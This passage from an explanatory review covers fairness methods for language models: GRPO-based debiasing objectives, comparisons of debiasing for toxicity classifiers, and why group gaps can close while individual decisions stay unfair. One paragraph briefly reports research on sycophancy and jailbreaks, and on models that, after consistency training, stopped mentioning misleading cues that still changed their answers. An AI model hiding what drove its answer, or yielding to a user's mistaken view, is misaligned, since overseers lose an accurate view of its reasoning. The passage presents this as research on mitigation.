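Demir and colleagues changed how GRPO uses the reward model's scores but left the reward model itself unchanged. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts from four public sources, including health questions and general requests to chatbots. The prompts differ in race (Black or white) in 1,636 pairs and in gender (female or male) in 946. One language model wrote the pairs and another reviewed and labelled them, following a policy developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, race or gender should not affect the answer, and the researchers trained only on these in the main experiments. The other pairs either call for different answers or allow them. The researchers divided the data into four parts and tested each model on the part left out of its training.

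They compared ordinary GRPO with four modified versions. Below, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts in a pair, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers to them.

**Response matching** compares the probabilities for each next word. Given the same partial answer, the model should make the same predictions whichever prompt it received. The loss adds the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

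Here $n$ is the length of the answer, and $d_i$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts at position $i$. It measures how far apart the probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

**Reward symmetrisation** scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average:

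$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

The function $\tau$ swaps the group words in the answer, so that an answer about a female patient becomes one about a male patient. It follows fixed rules and leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged, but it does not change names. Averaging favours answers that score well under both prompts, but it does not penalise a difference between the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it ranks above one that scores 5 under both.

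**Reward expectation matching** compares the average rewards of the answers to each prompt, $\mu$ and $\mu'$, and adds a correction that reduces

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

The answers can differ freely in wording. The weakness is that $\mu$ and $\mu'$ come from different prompts, and rewards for different prompts may not be on the same scale.

**Transformed reward expectation matching** avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers to the male prompt, rewrites them to refer to a woman, and compares their average reward under the female prompt with that of the answers originally written for her. It then does the reverse under the male prompt:

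$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathrm{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathrm{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

Two invented cases show the difference between the last two objectives. The numbers are average rewards.

| Average reward or loss | Same answers, different scales | Tailored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Female prompt: answers written for women | 5 | 6 |
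| Female prompt: rewritten answers for men | 5 | 4 |
| Male prompt: answers written for men | 7 | 6 |
| Male prompt: rewritten answers for women | 7 | 4 |
| Loss in reward expectation matching | ½(5 − 7)² = 2 | ½(6 − 6)² = 0 |
| Loss in the transformed version | 0 + 0 = 0 | ½(6 − 4)² + ½(6 − 4)² = 4 |

In the first case, the plain version penalises a model that treats both groups alike. In the second, it misses a model that tailors its answers. The transformed version handles both cases correctly.

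GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the researchers turn the loss into a correction. Let $\delta$ and $\delta'$ be the two differences inside the brackets of the formula. For an answer to $x$ with reward $r_i$ under its own prompt and $r_i^{\tau}$ after rewriting, the training reward is

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = r_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\big[-\delta\,(r_i - \bar{r}) + \delta'\,(r_i^{\tau} - \bar{r}^{\tau})\big]$$

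where $r_i^{\text{GRPO}}$ is the usual standardised reward and the bars mark averages over the other answers to the same prompt. In the tailored case above, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are both 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, an answer for women that scores 8 under the female prompt and 4 after rewriting gets a correction of 0.1 × (−2 × 2 + 2 × 0) = −0.4. One that scores 6 under both prompts gets 0.1 × (−2 × 0 + 2 × 2) = +0.4. Credit moves from the tailored answer to the one that suits both groups.

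Even a loss of zero would not prove that two people receive the same advice, because the objective compares average rewards and the reward model can give equal scores to answers with different content.

### Slower growth, but no prevention

All the training methods reached similar general helpfulness, measured by the reward for answers to prompts that do not mention people. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. The four modified versions slowed the growth of bias, but all left the model more biased than it was at the start. Reward expectation matching, for example, finished with a far larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model.

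Three language models rated the open answers on whether the advice would stay the same after a swap, whether the answer assumed the same level of ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether the answer avoided needless remarks about the group. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria, and the transformed version had the best overall score.

The published examples show roughly what the scores mean. Each score below is out of 100 and is for the worse-rated side of a pair of prompts.

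| Request | Ordinary GRPO | Response matching | Reward symmetrisation | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a Medicare plan for a white or Black grandmother | 46.9 | | | 95.3 |
| The schooling of a typical male or female chef | 60.9 | | | 92.2 |
| The role of a male or female change-management executive | | 26.6 | 37.5 | |
| Disneyland rides for a ten-year-old boy or girl | | 64.1 | 71.9 | |

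After ordinary GRPO, the model wrote that helping a Black grandmother required "culturally competent" support, but gave no such advice for a white one. After reward symmetrisation, its answer to a woman asking about mortgages described a fixed rate as safer for women, while a man received a plain comparison. The researchers suspect that remarks about identity persist after symmetrisation because they score well under both prompts. The transformed version's remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers.

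These are selected examples, not averages. The judges saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine the swap, so they could miss differences obvious side by side. On prompts where the group should not matter, all three judges gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only fair. Averaging over many answers reduces this noise but does not correct a bias that all three share.

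Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but poorly on open-ended ones. A forced choice depends on the probabilities for a single word, which the objective controls directly. A long answer depends on many such predictions, so small differences add up. If the two prompts led to a different word at 1% of positions, with each position independent of the others, a one-word answer would match 99% of the time, but a 300-word answer would match throughout only about 5% of the time. Once one answer has mentioned inclusion, later sentences can build on it. The objective does not measure this drift, because it compares predictions after the same partial answer.

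In the executive example, the next-word probabilities diverged by only 0.007 on average, but the finished answers diverged by 0.26. The male executive was given the job of aligning change with business strategy, while the female executive became an "Inclusion Champion" who built gender into every project.

The question-answering benchmark BBQ did not reveal the problem. On its ambiguous questions, the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored as less biased than the starting model, even though the trained model's open-ended answers had become worse on every criterion.

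Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 in the transformed version reduced the DiscrimEval gap, but it also reduced helpfulness and the judges' scores. Mixing in prompts for which the group does matter made the DiscrimEval gap grow as much as under ordinary GRPO, although the open answers remained better. The evidence comes from one small language model, one reward model and two comparisons between groups, so larger models might respond differently.

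### Fairer rewards and consistency training

Correcting the reward model itself may also be worthwhile. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to take a particular group's view does not fully fix this.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models under constraints that limit how much a model's average agreement with human preferences may differ between groups. The paper proves that a language model tuned on the constrained reward will be no less fair than one tuned on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. The guarantee only compares the two models, so both could still be unfair.

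One of their constraints is called counterfactual fairness, but it compares group averages among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age, rather than comparing a text with its swapped copy. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the bias score of Gemma 2 2B fell from 14.7 to 10.6 with this constraint and to 6.8 with demographic parity. Given how little BBQ revealed in the Meta experiments, we can infer little about open answers from these results.

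*BiasGRPO* (2026) trains a reward model to detect bias and uses it in GRPO. Demir and colleagues note that such methods score each answer separately, so they can miss cases where two answers are each acceptable but unequal. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses GRPO to make recommendations, such as which university courses to consider, more consistent across prompts that differ only in gender.

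Consistency training applies the same idea to other irrelevant details in a prompt. *Position* (2026) calls for training language models to be self-consistent, and treats demographic bias as one case among several, alongside sensitivity to paraphrases. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a clean prompt and train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's support for a wrong answer. In a second version, they match the model's internal vectors instead of its words. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with the user's mistake. For social groups, it is difficult to choose the clean prompt, since neither "man" nor "woman" is the neutral version of the other.

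Matching whole answers can also hide the influence of a cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. After such training, two open models mentioned the misleading cue less often, even when it had changed their answer. Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. If $p$ is that rate with the cue, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate without it, and $T$ is 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the reward is

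$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

Suppose a model picks the suggested wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Picking it then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and avoiding it earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The formula closely resembles the correction in reward expectation matching, but uses a yes-or-no behaviour in place of the reward.

Rate matching reduced the influence of new kinds of cue at least as well as matching whole answers did, and it mostly preserved the model's mentions of the cues. It also works without a clean prompt, because the target can be the average rate over all versions of the prompt. This would suit decisions such as whether to interview an applicant, but Imran and colleagues tested rate matching only on misleading cues, not on social groups.

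## What happened when debiased models were measured both ways?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and fairness instructions lowered individual unfairness (IU) in every setting where Wang and colleagues tried them. But for race, CDA also widened the gaps in error rates between groups. The other methods gave mixed results, and a smaller accuracy gap did not reliably come with lower IU. Few studies report both group and individual measures for the same models, and of those, Wang and colleagues' study covers the most methods.

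### Models, methods and test sets

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa as toxicity detectors, both in the ordinary way and with six debiasing methods: group balance, group-class balance, CDA, extra dropout, attention-entropy regularisation and causal debiasing. They trained separate models for race, gender and religion, and others for all three together. Across two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, this gives 24 comparisons between each method and ordinary fine-tuning.

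They also prompted Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no. Each model answered in four settings: without a fairness prompt, with a few worked examples, with the imagination prompt, and with the fairness instruction. This gave 18 comparisons for each kind of prompt.

The researchers trained all the fine-tuned models on the same number of examples. To do this, they left out the step of Causal-Debias that adds similar sentences from outside sources, which weakened the method.

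The Civil Comments test set has 2,000 comments per group for race and gender, and 1,000 per group for religion. The researchers don't specify "per group" when they list these sizes, but elsewhere they count 4,000 predictions for race. The Jigsaw test sets are smaller, with 400 comments per group for race, 800 for gender and 200 for religion. Both datasets draw on the same commenting platform's archive, so they are not fully independent tests.

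Each figure in the main results probably comes from a single training run, though the paper does not state the number of runs. With 2,000 comments per group, one comment changes a group's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, and every accuracy gap for race and gender on Civil Comments is an exact multiple of 0.05. Averages over several runs would rarely all be exact multiples.

### BERT and race on Civil Comments

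| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap | FPR gap | FNR gap | Average IU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.38 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Group balance | 79.25 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Group-class balance | 78.00 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| CDA | 76.83 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.53 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.15 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
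| Causal debiasing | 78.80 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |

After causal debiasing, the model labelled 1,576 of the 2,000 comments about each group correctly, so its accuracy gap was zero, which made it the fairest model in the table by that measure. But individual unfairness (IU) rose, and the false positive gap grew from 0.50 to 3.90 points.

In contrast, CDA cut IU by 84%, but the false positive gap grew to nearly 6 points and the false negative gap to more than 18. It also had the lowest accuracy. One possible reason is that swapped copies replaced some original comments, since the number of training examples was fixed.

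Which attribute looks like the biggest problem also depends on the measure. Ordinary BERT's accuracy gap was 18.07 for religion and 2.05 for race, but its IU was 1.27 for religion and 3.17 for race. This contrast is partly due to the formulas, because having three groups inflates the gap score and lets swap effects cancel out in IU. Both orderings were the same for RoBERTa and for the models trained on all three attributes.

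### Which of these changes are more than noise?

Later experiments in the same paper retest some of the methods, which shows roughly how much IU varies between runs. The figures below are for race. Those for the two balancing methods and CDA are calculated from the differences Wang and colleagues report when they combine methods. They don't name the model or dataset for these, but BERT on Civil Comments seems likely.

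| Training | IU in the main results | IU in later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.17 | 3.64 |
| Group balance | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Group-class balance | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| CDA | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The two results for group-class balance differ by 1.38, about twice the 0.66 rise after causal debiasing, so that rise could be chance. The drop under CDA is far too large to be chance.

The other models confirm this. For race on Civil Comments, causal debiasing had these effects:

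| Model | Accuracy gap | Average IU |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for race | 2.05 → 0.00 | 3.17 → 3.83 |
| BERT, trained for all three attributes | 2.00 → 2.20 | 3.99 → 3.54 |
| RoBERTa, trained for race | 2.80 → 2.65 | 2.56 → 4.06 |
| RoBERTa, trained for all three attributes | 2.95 → 3.35 | 4.14 → 3.56 |

The accuracy gap closed only once, and the other three changes are much smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points. The experiments therefore do not show that causal debiasing closes the accuracy gap or raises IU, only that a model can reach a gap of zero without any improvement in IU. Without any fairness prompt, Qwen3-4B also had an accuracy gap of exactly zero for gender, but its IU was 2.41, compared with 0.66 for ordinary BERT, whose gap was 3.30.

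Across all six methods, there are 72 comparisons on Civil Comments. The accuracy gap narrowed in 48 of them, and in those cases individual unfairness (IU) fell 20 times, rose 27 times and stayed the same once. The gap widened in 22, and IU fell in 13 of those. Random changes would give roughly the same split, so these results don't prove that reducing one measure tends to increase the other. But a developer who sees the accuracy gap shrink has no reason to assume that IU has fallen too.

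Group gaps are also harder to measure than IU. Wang and colleagues used models' scores on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments to predict which models would be fairest on the test set. The predictions worked well for IU, with the prompted models ranked in exactly the right order, but were no better than chance for the group gaps. IU compares two versions of the same comment, so differences between comments largely cancel out, whereas a group gap compares one set of comments with another.

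False negative gaps are especially uncertain because they depend only on the toxic comments. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) describes a set of 2,000 Civil Comments texts that mention Black or white people, of which 29.4% were toxic. If the share were the same here, each group would have about 590 toxic comments, and the standard error of the gap could be as high as 2.9 points. At that standard error, BERT's ordinary gap of 10.04 would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

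### CDA's gains and costs

CDA lowered IU in all 24 comparisons, and no other fine-tuning method in the main results came close to that record. For race on Civil Comments, it also widened both error gaps in all four models:

| Model | Average IU | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for race | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 5.88 | 10.04 → 18.45 |
| BERT, trained for all three attributes | 3.99 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 6.38 | 8.44 → 20.35 |
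| RoBERTa, trained for race | 2.56 → 0.82 | 2.84 → 6.37 | 15.46 → 15.91 |
| RoBERTa, trained for all three attributes | 4.14 → 1.13 | 2.24 → 5.93 | 13.55 → 18.80 |

The four models were tested on the same kind of comments, so anything unusual about that sample could affect all four results. But on Jigsaw, the false positive gap for race also widened in all four models, and the false negative gap widened in three.

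For the other attributes, treating swapped copies alike did not always make error rates less equal. For religion on Civil Comments, CDA narrowed the false positive gap in all four models, while the false negative gap fell in two and rose in two. The results for gender were mixed.

The effects of the remaining methods on IU depended heavily on the dataset. Attention-entropy regularisation reduced IU in at most two of twelve comparisons on Civil Comments but in half of those on Jigsaw. Causal debiasing lowered IU for gender in every model on Civil Comments and in none on Jigsaw, while for religion it lowered IU in one model on Civil Comments and in all four on Jigsaw. Group balance raised IU for race in all four models on Civil Comments, but on Jigsaw it raised IU in two and lowered it slightly in the other two.

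### Prompted models

The fairness instruction lowered IU in all 18 comparisons and raised accuracy in all of them as well. The other prompts depended on the model, as the average IU for race on Civil Comments shows:

| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness prompt | 2.13 | 2.55 | 3.27 |
| Worked examples | 1.39 | 3.18 | 4.23 |
| Fairness imagination | 2.65 | 2.98 | 2.54 |
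| Fairness instruction | 1.35 | 2.02 | 2.45 |

Worked examples lowered individual unfairness (IU) for Llama and raised it for both Qwen models, for every attribute and dataset. In the two smaller models, the imagination prompt raised IU for race and gender but lowered it for religion. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered IU throughout, and for gender and religion it left IU lower than the instruction did.

Unlike CDA, the instruction often improved both kinds of measure. On Civil Comments, it cut Llama's false positive gap for religion from 36.81 to 7.00 and Qwen3-4B's from 21.07 to 4.67. It helped Qwen3-8B less, leaving that gap at 28.60 and widening the false negative gaps for all three attributes.

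Without a fairness prompt, the three models were poor at detecting toxic comments. They were right 64%, 70% and 59% of the time, while always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time if about 29% of the race comments were toxic. Part of the prompt's effect may therefore have been to change how readily the models called comments toxic in general.

The largest of the three models has eight billion parameters, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, a sentence or two of reasoning reduced the racial gap substantially, so the results may not carry over to large models that reason first. The results also don't show what a fairness instruction does in longer, more realistic prompts, where such instructions failed in the hiring tests.

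### Penalising reliance on sensitive words

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce a model's reliance on sensitive words directly. An attribution score is a number for how much one input word contributed to a prediction. During training, they added the average score of the sensitive words to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j$$

Here $m$ is the number of sensitive words in the comment, $a_j$ is the size of the attribution score of the $j$th one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. There are many ways to compute $a_j$. One of the most successful, input times gradient, multiplies the word's vector $e_j$ by the rate at which the output $f$ changes with that vector, then takes the length of the result:

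$$a_j = \left\lVert e_j \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} \right\rVert$$

The length can be the sum of the absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of squares (L2). The method needs a list of sensitive words but no swapped copies, which can be ungrammatical or nonsensical.

With most ways of computing the score, the penalty substantially reduced the false negative gap for all three attributes and reduced IU for race. Accuracy changed little. These results are averages over three runs, so they are more reliable than the main results.

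The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each measure of unfairness, using the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the unfairness score. So the model with the reported IU need not be the model with the reported false negative gap, and the study does not establish that one penalised model does well on both. The results for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a path from a blank input to the real one, suggest that there may be a conflict. With the L1 penalty, BERT's IU for race fell from 3.64 to 2.98 and its false negative gap from 8.85 to 2.14, but its accuracy gap apparently grew from 1.63 to 3.34. (The paper prints the same 3.34 for the false positive gap, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

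The penalty also worked with a short word list. For gender, the researchers penalised reliance on only five pronouns but measured fairness with the full list of 222 words per gender, and the results were only slightly worse. This is encouraging because Garg and colleagues' pairing penalty helped little with identity words outside its training list. But pronouns are very common, so they may account for much of the gender information in the comments.

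In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) trained a model's attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label. The model's explanations improved markedly, but its fairness was only comparable to that of other methods.

### Combined methods and an IU of zero

The lowest IU came from combining a penalty with one of the data methods. These are the results for race:

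| Training data | No penalty | Input times gradient, L1 | Input times gradient, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.64 | 1.47 | 2.76 |
| Group balance | 4.50 | 0.01 | 2.16 |
| Group-class balance | 3.05 | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| CDA | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

For gender, all three combinations with the L1 penalty also brought IU to 0.01 or less. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report only IU for them, not accuracy or group gaps.

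Without accuracy figures, readers can't tell how useful these models are, since a detector that gives every comment the same score also has an IU of zero. The paper doesn't say how the researchers chose $\alpha$ here. If they chose it as in their other experiments, a useless detector is unlikely, because that method also considered accuracy. It would have accepted a loss of only about 2.3 points of accuracy in exchange for removing all of ordinary BERT's IU for race.

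Group gaps are also missing for the combined methods. CDA alone produced a very low IU for race but wide gaps in error rates, and the combined methods may have the same problem.

### How high is "high"?

Ordinary BERT's average IU of 3.17 for race is a probability shift of only about three percentage points, and no model in the main results had an IU above 6. When Wang and colleagues write that IU remains high after debiasing, they mean high compared with the other models in the study.

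No agreed threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable values. Garg and colleagues leave open how large a change in score they would tolerate after a swap. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes a system that combines unfairness within sentences and unfairness between groups into one risk score, with equal weights by default. The system adds a corrective prompt when the score passes a threshold that the researchers chose themselves.

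Very different changes in scores can also produce the same average. If every comment's score moves by three points, few decisions will change. If 97 of 100 comments do not move and three go from almost certainly harmless to almost certainly toxic, the average is about the same, but three people have their comments removed. Wang and colleagues do not report how many labels changed, but their detection experiments suggest that the unfairness is concentrated. The half of Qwen3-4B's race predictions that relied most on sensitive words averaged an IU of 5.02, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

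### Other studies with both measures

Garg and colleagues, who averaged their results over ten runs, reported less favourable findings on CDA. It barely lowered the average swap effect on short harmless comments, and the effect grew from 18.0 to 22.6 points on harmless sentences built from templates. CDA did narrow the false positive gap in their study, whereas it widened this gap for race in BERT and RoBERTa. The studies differ in their models and identity words, so neither result can be taken as typical of CDA.

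A Dutch experiment found improvements on both measures, with one exception. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, started with 2,649 social media posts that contained at least one of 85 group terms. They used four methods to make copies with the group terms swapped, and used each set to fine-tune BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. A language model produced two of the sets, choosing replacement terms freely for one and from the list for the other. The third set kept only swaps that another model rated at least as likely as the original sentence. The fourth used a dictionary sorted by grammar and type of group.

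The test used 34 short phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group term. Half of the phrases were toxic. The swap columns show the average change in the model's label. A value of 1 would mean that every swap changed the label.

| Swapped copies used in training | Swap effect, toxic | Swap effect, harmless | Difference in share labelled toxic | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
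| None | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Language model, from the list | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Likely sentences only | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Every set of copies narrowed the group gaps and almost eliminated the swap effect on harmless phrases. But the swap effect on toxic phrases roughly doubled or tripled, falling only for skin colour terms. Bauer and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic copies added noise to the training data. Yet the set of likely sentences gave the best results on both measures, even though many of its copies were ungrammatical. It was also the largest set, with 49,104 copies, so the amount of data may have mattered more than its quality.

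The test's design makes the measures more likely to agree. The group gaps compare broad categories, such as religion and age, and every category appears in the same 34 phrases. A model whose label never changed after a swap would therefore have no group gaps on this test. With real comments, group gaps can remain even when IU is low.

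## Why can group gaps close while single decisions stay unfair?

A group gap can close because unfair decisions in opposite directions offset each other, or because favouritism towards a group offsets a disadvantage it faces from another source. Both effects are arithmetic and can happen with any model. Equal group averages also don't determine which individuals a model accepts, and they can hide unfair treatment of subgroups. Experiments on language models show that flip rates and group gaps can move in opposite directions, and that models pick up cues to a person's group from anonymised texts. The evidence that equally fair models disagree about individuals comes from tabular data, so applying it to text is an inference.

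### Opposite effects cancel out

Suppose that a model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and accepts 300 of each. An auditor then changes only the group named in every application and runs the model again, with the same result for both groups:

| Original decision | Decision after the swap | Applicants in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 240 |
| Accept | Reject | 60 |
| Reject | Accept | 60 |
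| Reject | Reject | 640 |

The acceptance rate is 30% for both groups, so the gap is zero, and both rates stay at 30% when each application is changed to name the other group. Yet 12% of the individual decisions change. Of the 300 accepted applicants, 60 (20%) would have been rejected if their application had named the other group.

Let $s_i$ be the signed swap effect for text $i$. For any $n$ texts,

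$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i| \;\ge\; \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right|$$

With two groups, the left side is the mean individual unfairness (IU), and the right side is the size of the average swap effect. In the example, 60 effects are −1, 60 are +1 and 880 are zero, so the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0. The two sides are equal only if no two effects have opposite signs. Mean IU is therefore always at least as large as the size of the average swap effect, but a small average puts no useful upper limit on it. If a model accepts half of each group, the average can be zero even though every decision changes after a swap.

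Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, observed group and individual fairness diverge in language models. They turned records from three datasets into short descriptions of people and asked three open models, each with about 32 billion parameters, to predict income, reoffending or credit default. Each description had a copy that differed only in the person's sex or race. The models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning.

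Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. The group gap grew in four combinations, shrank in four and hardly moved in one, and it never changed by more than 3.5 points. For QwQ-32B on the income data, the gap narrowed by 1.8 points while the flip rate rose from 3.2% to 9.0%. An auditor who measured only the gap would have concluded that reasoning made this model fairer.

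Pan and colleagues found that reasoning changed the answers for both groups in nearly the same proportions, but within a pair, one version often kept its initial answer while the other moved towards the opposite one. Across all tests, reasoning created 3,508 flips and removed 620. In the pairs with new flips, the average difference between the two versions' probabilities rose from 0.02 to 0.84, so few of them were borderline cases.

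The comparison is between two ways of running a model, not between a model and its debiased version, and some of the flips may come from general sensitivity to wording. But the result is relevant to Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, in which a sentence or two of reasoning narrowed the racial gap. That narrower gap does not show that fewer candidates would have received a different answer under another name.

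### The two parts of a gap

Cancellation can also happen between the effect of the group words and the effect of everything else in the texts. Let $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ be the model's average outputs for the texts of groups A and B, and let $\bar f_{A \to B}$ be its average output for A's texts after a swap to group B. Adding and subtracting this last average splits the gap into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar f_B - \bar f_A}_{\text{gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{\left(\bar f_{A \to B} - \bar f_A\right)}_{\text{average swap effect on A's texts}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(\bar f_B - \bar f_{A \to B}\right)}_{\text{remaining difference}}$$

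The remaining difference is between two sets of texts that now name the same group, so it comes from whatever else distinguishes them, such as qualifications, subject matter, dialect or proxies. The equation also holds for error rates if all the texts have the same correct label. For the false positive rate, for example, A's texts, B's texts and the swapped copies must all be harmless comments.

In an invented example, equally qualified men and women apply for the same job. Half of the women list netball as a hobby, and none of the men do. Three models each give every man a 30% chance of an interview, but they differ in how they treat women's names and netball. The figures are average chances of an interview, in percent, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

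| Model | Men | Men's résumés with women's names | Women | Average swap effect | Remaining difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names, takes off 20 points for netball | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Takes off 20 points for netball, adds 10 for a woman's name | 30 | 40 | 30 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ignores names and netball | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the top row has an IU of zero because names don't affect its decisions, but it still selects women for interview less often. A developer who trains it further until the interview rates match may end up with the model in the middle row. Its gap is zero, but everyone's chance of an interview now depends on whether their name is a man's or a woman's. Women who list netball have a 20% chance and other women a 40% chance, so the correction has not repaired the harm to the women originally affected. The model in the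 bottom row has neither problem, but an audit of interview rates alone cannot distinguish it from the model in the middle row.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) does not directly limit the remaining difference, which is how it could reduce BERT's individual unfairness (IU) for race while the false negative gap widened.

The auditor's choice of which group's texts to swap changes the split but not the gap itself. Suppose a model reacts to a woman's name only on strong résumés, and the men in the sample have more of those. Swapping the names on the men's résumés will then give a larger average effect than swapping them on the women's.

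### Many models with the same scores

Many different models can meet the same targets for accuracy and the group gap, a situation known as underspecification. These models can still make different decisions about the same person.

Suppose that two models are each right about 90% of the people in both groups, so neither has an accuracy gap. If they make their mistakes about different people, they disagree about 20% of everyone. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove a general version of this. For $m$ competing models with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in every group, the share of people who receive conflicting decisions can be as high as

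$$\min(100\%,\; m\epsilon)$$

The proof divides each group into blocks, each containing a share $\epsilon$ of the group's members, and makes each model wrong about a different block. With ten models and an error rate of 10%, every person receives at least one wrong decision and at least one right one. The proof shows only that such models can exist if their form is unrestricted, not that ordinary training produces them.

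A fairness requirement can increase the number of models that tie for best. Long and colleagues give an example in which a model accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. Without a fairness requirement, one threshold makes the fewest errors. A limit on the difference in error rates between groups rules out that threshold and leaves two others that are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone who scores between those two is accepted under one and rejected under the other.

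The researchers then looked for the effect in real data on students. They trained ten models with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers for training, and applied methods for reducing group gaps to each model. Before correction, the ten models mostly agreed about US high-school students. After one correction method, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction varied between seeds almost as randomly as a coin flip. On data from a Brazilian university entrance exam, the average gap in error rates fell from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. The usual measures therefore showed an improvement with little loss of accuracy, but the models disagreed more than before about many individual students.

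Not every method had this cost. One produced models that agreed about 90% of the students in the Brazilian data. Long and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to average the scores of many models. If two teams each average $m$ independently trained models with equal weights, the chance that their scores for a given person differ by $\nu$ or more is at most

$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}$$

For a difference of 0.5, this limit is about 9% with 30 models and 0.0015% with 100. In the experiments, averages of 17 to 30 models varied no more than the original models had, and the group gaps stayed small. Training that many copies of a large language model would be expensive. Averaging also makes decisions more repeatable but not independent of group. If all the models favour men, their average will too.

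Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared different debiasing methods instead of different random seeds. They used five tabular datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending and credit default, and checked whose decisions each method changed from the original model's. In every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them.

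That figure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. The overlap counts only people who are on every list, so it is small, especially when one method changes few decisions. In the credit data, one method changed 0.42% of decisions and another changed 18.41%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2.3% even if everyone on the shorter list had also been on the longer one. The models were also only roughly comparable. On the income data, the methods for equalising acceptance rates ranged in accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%.

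The results for single methods do not have these problems. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to keep a second model from predicting a person's group. On the income data, it changed 11.6% of decisions in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. Chance therefore often determined whether debiasing affected a particular person.

Krco and colleagues also show that a gap can close at very different levels. These are the percentages of men and women whom each model predicted to have a high income:

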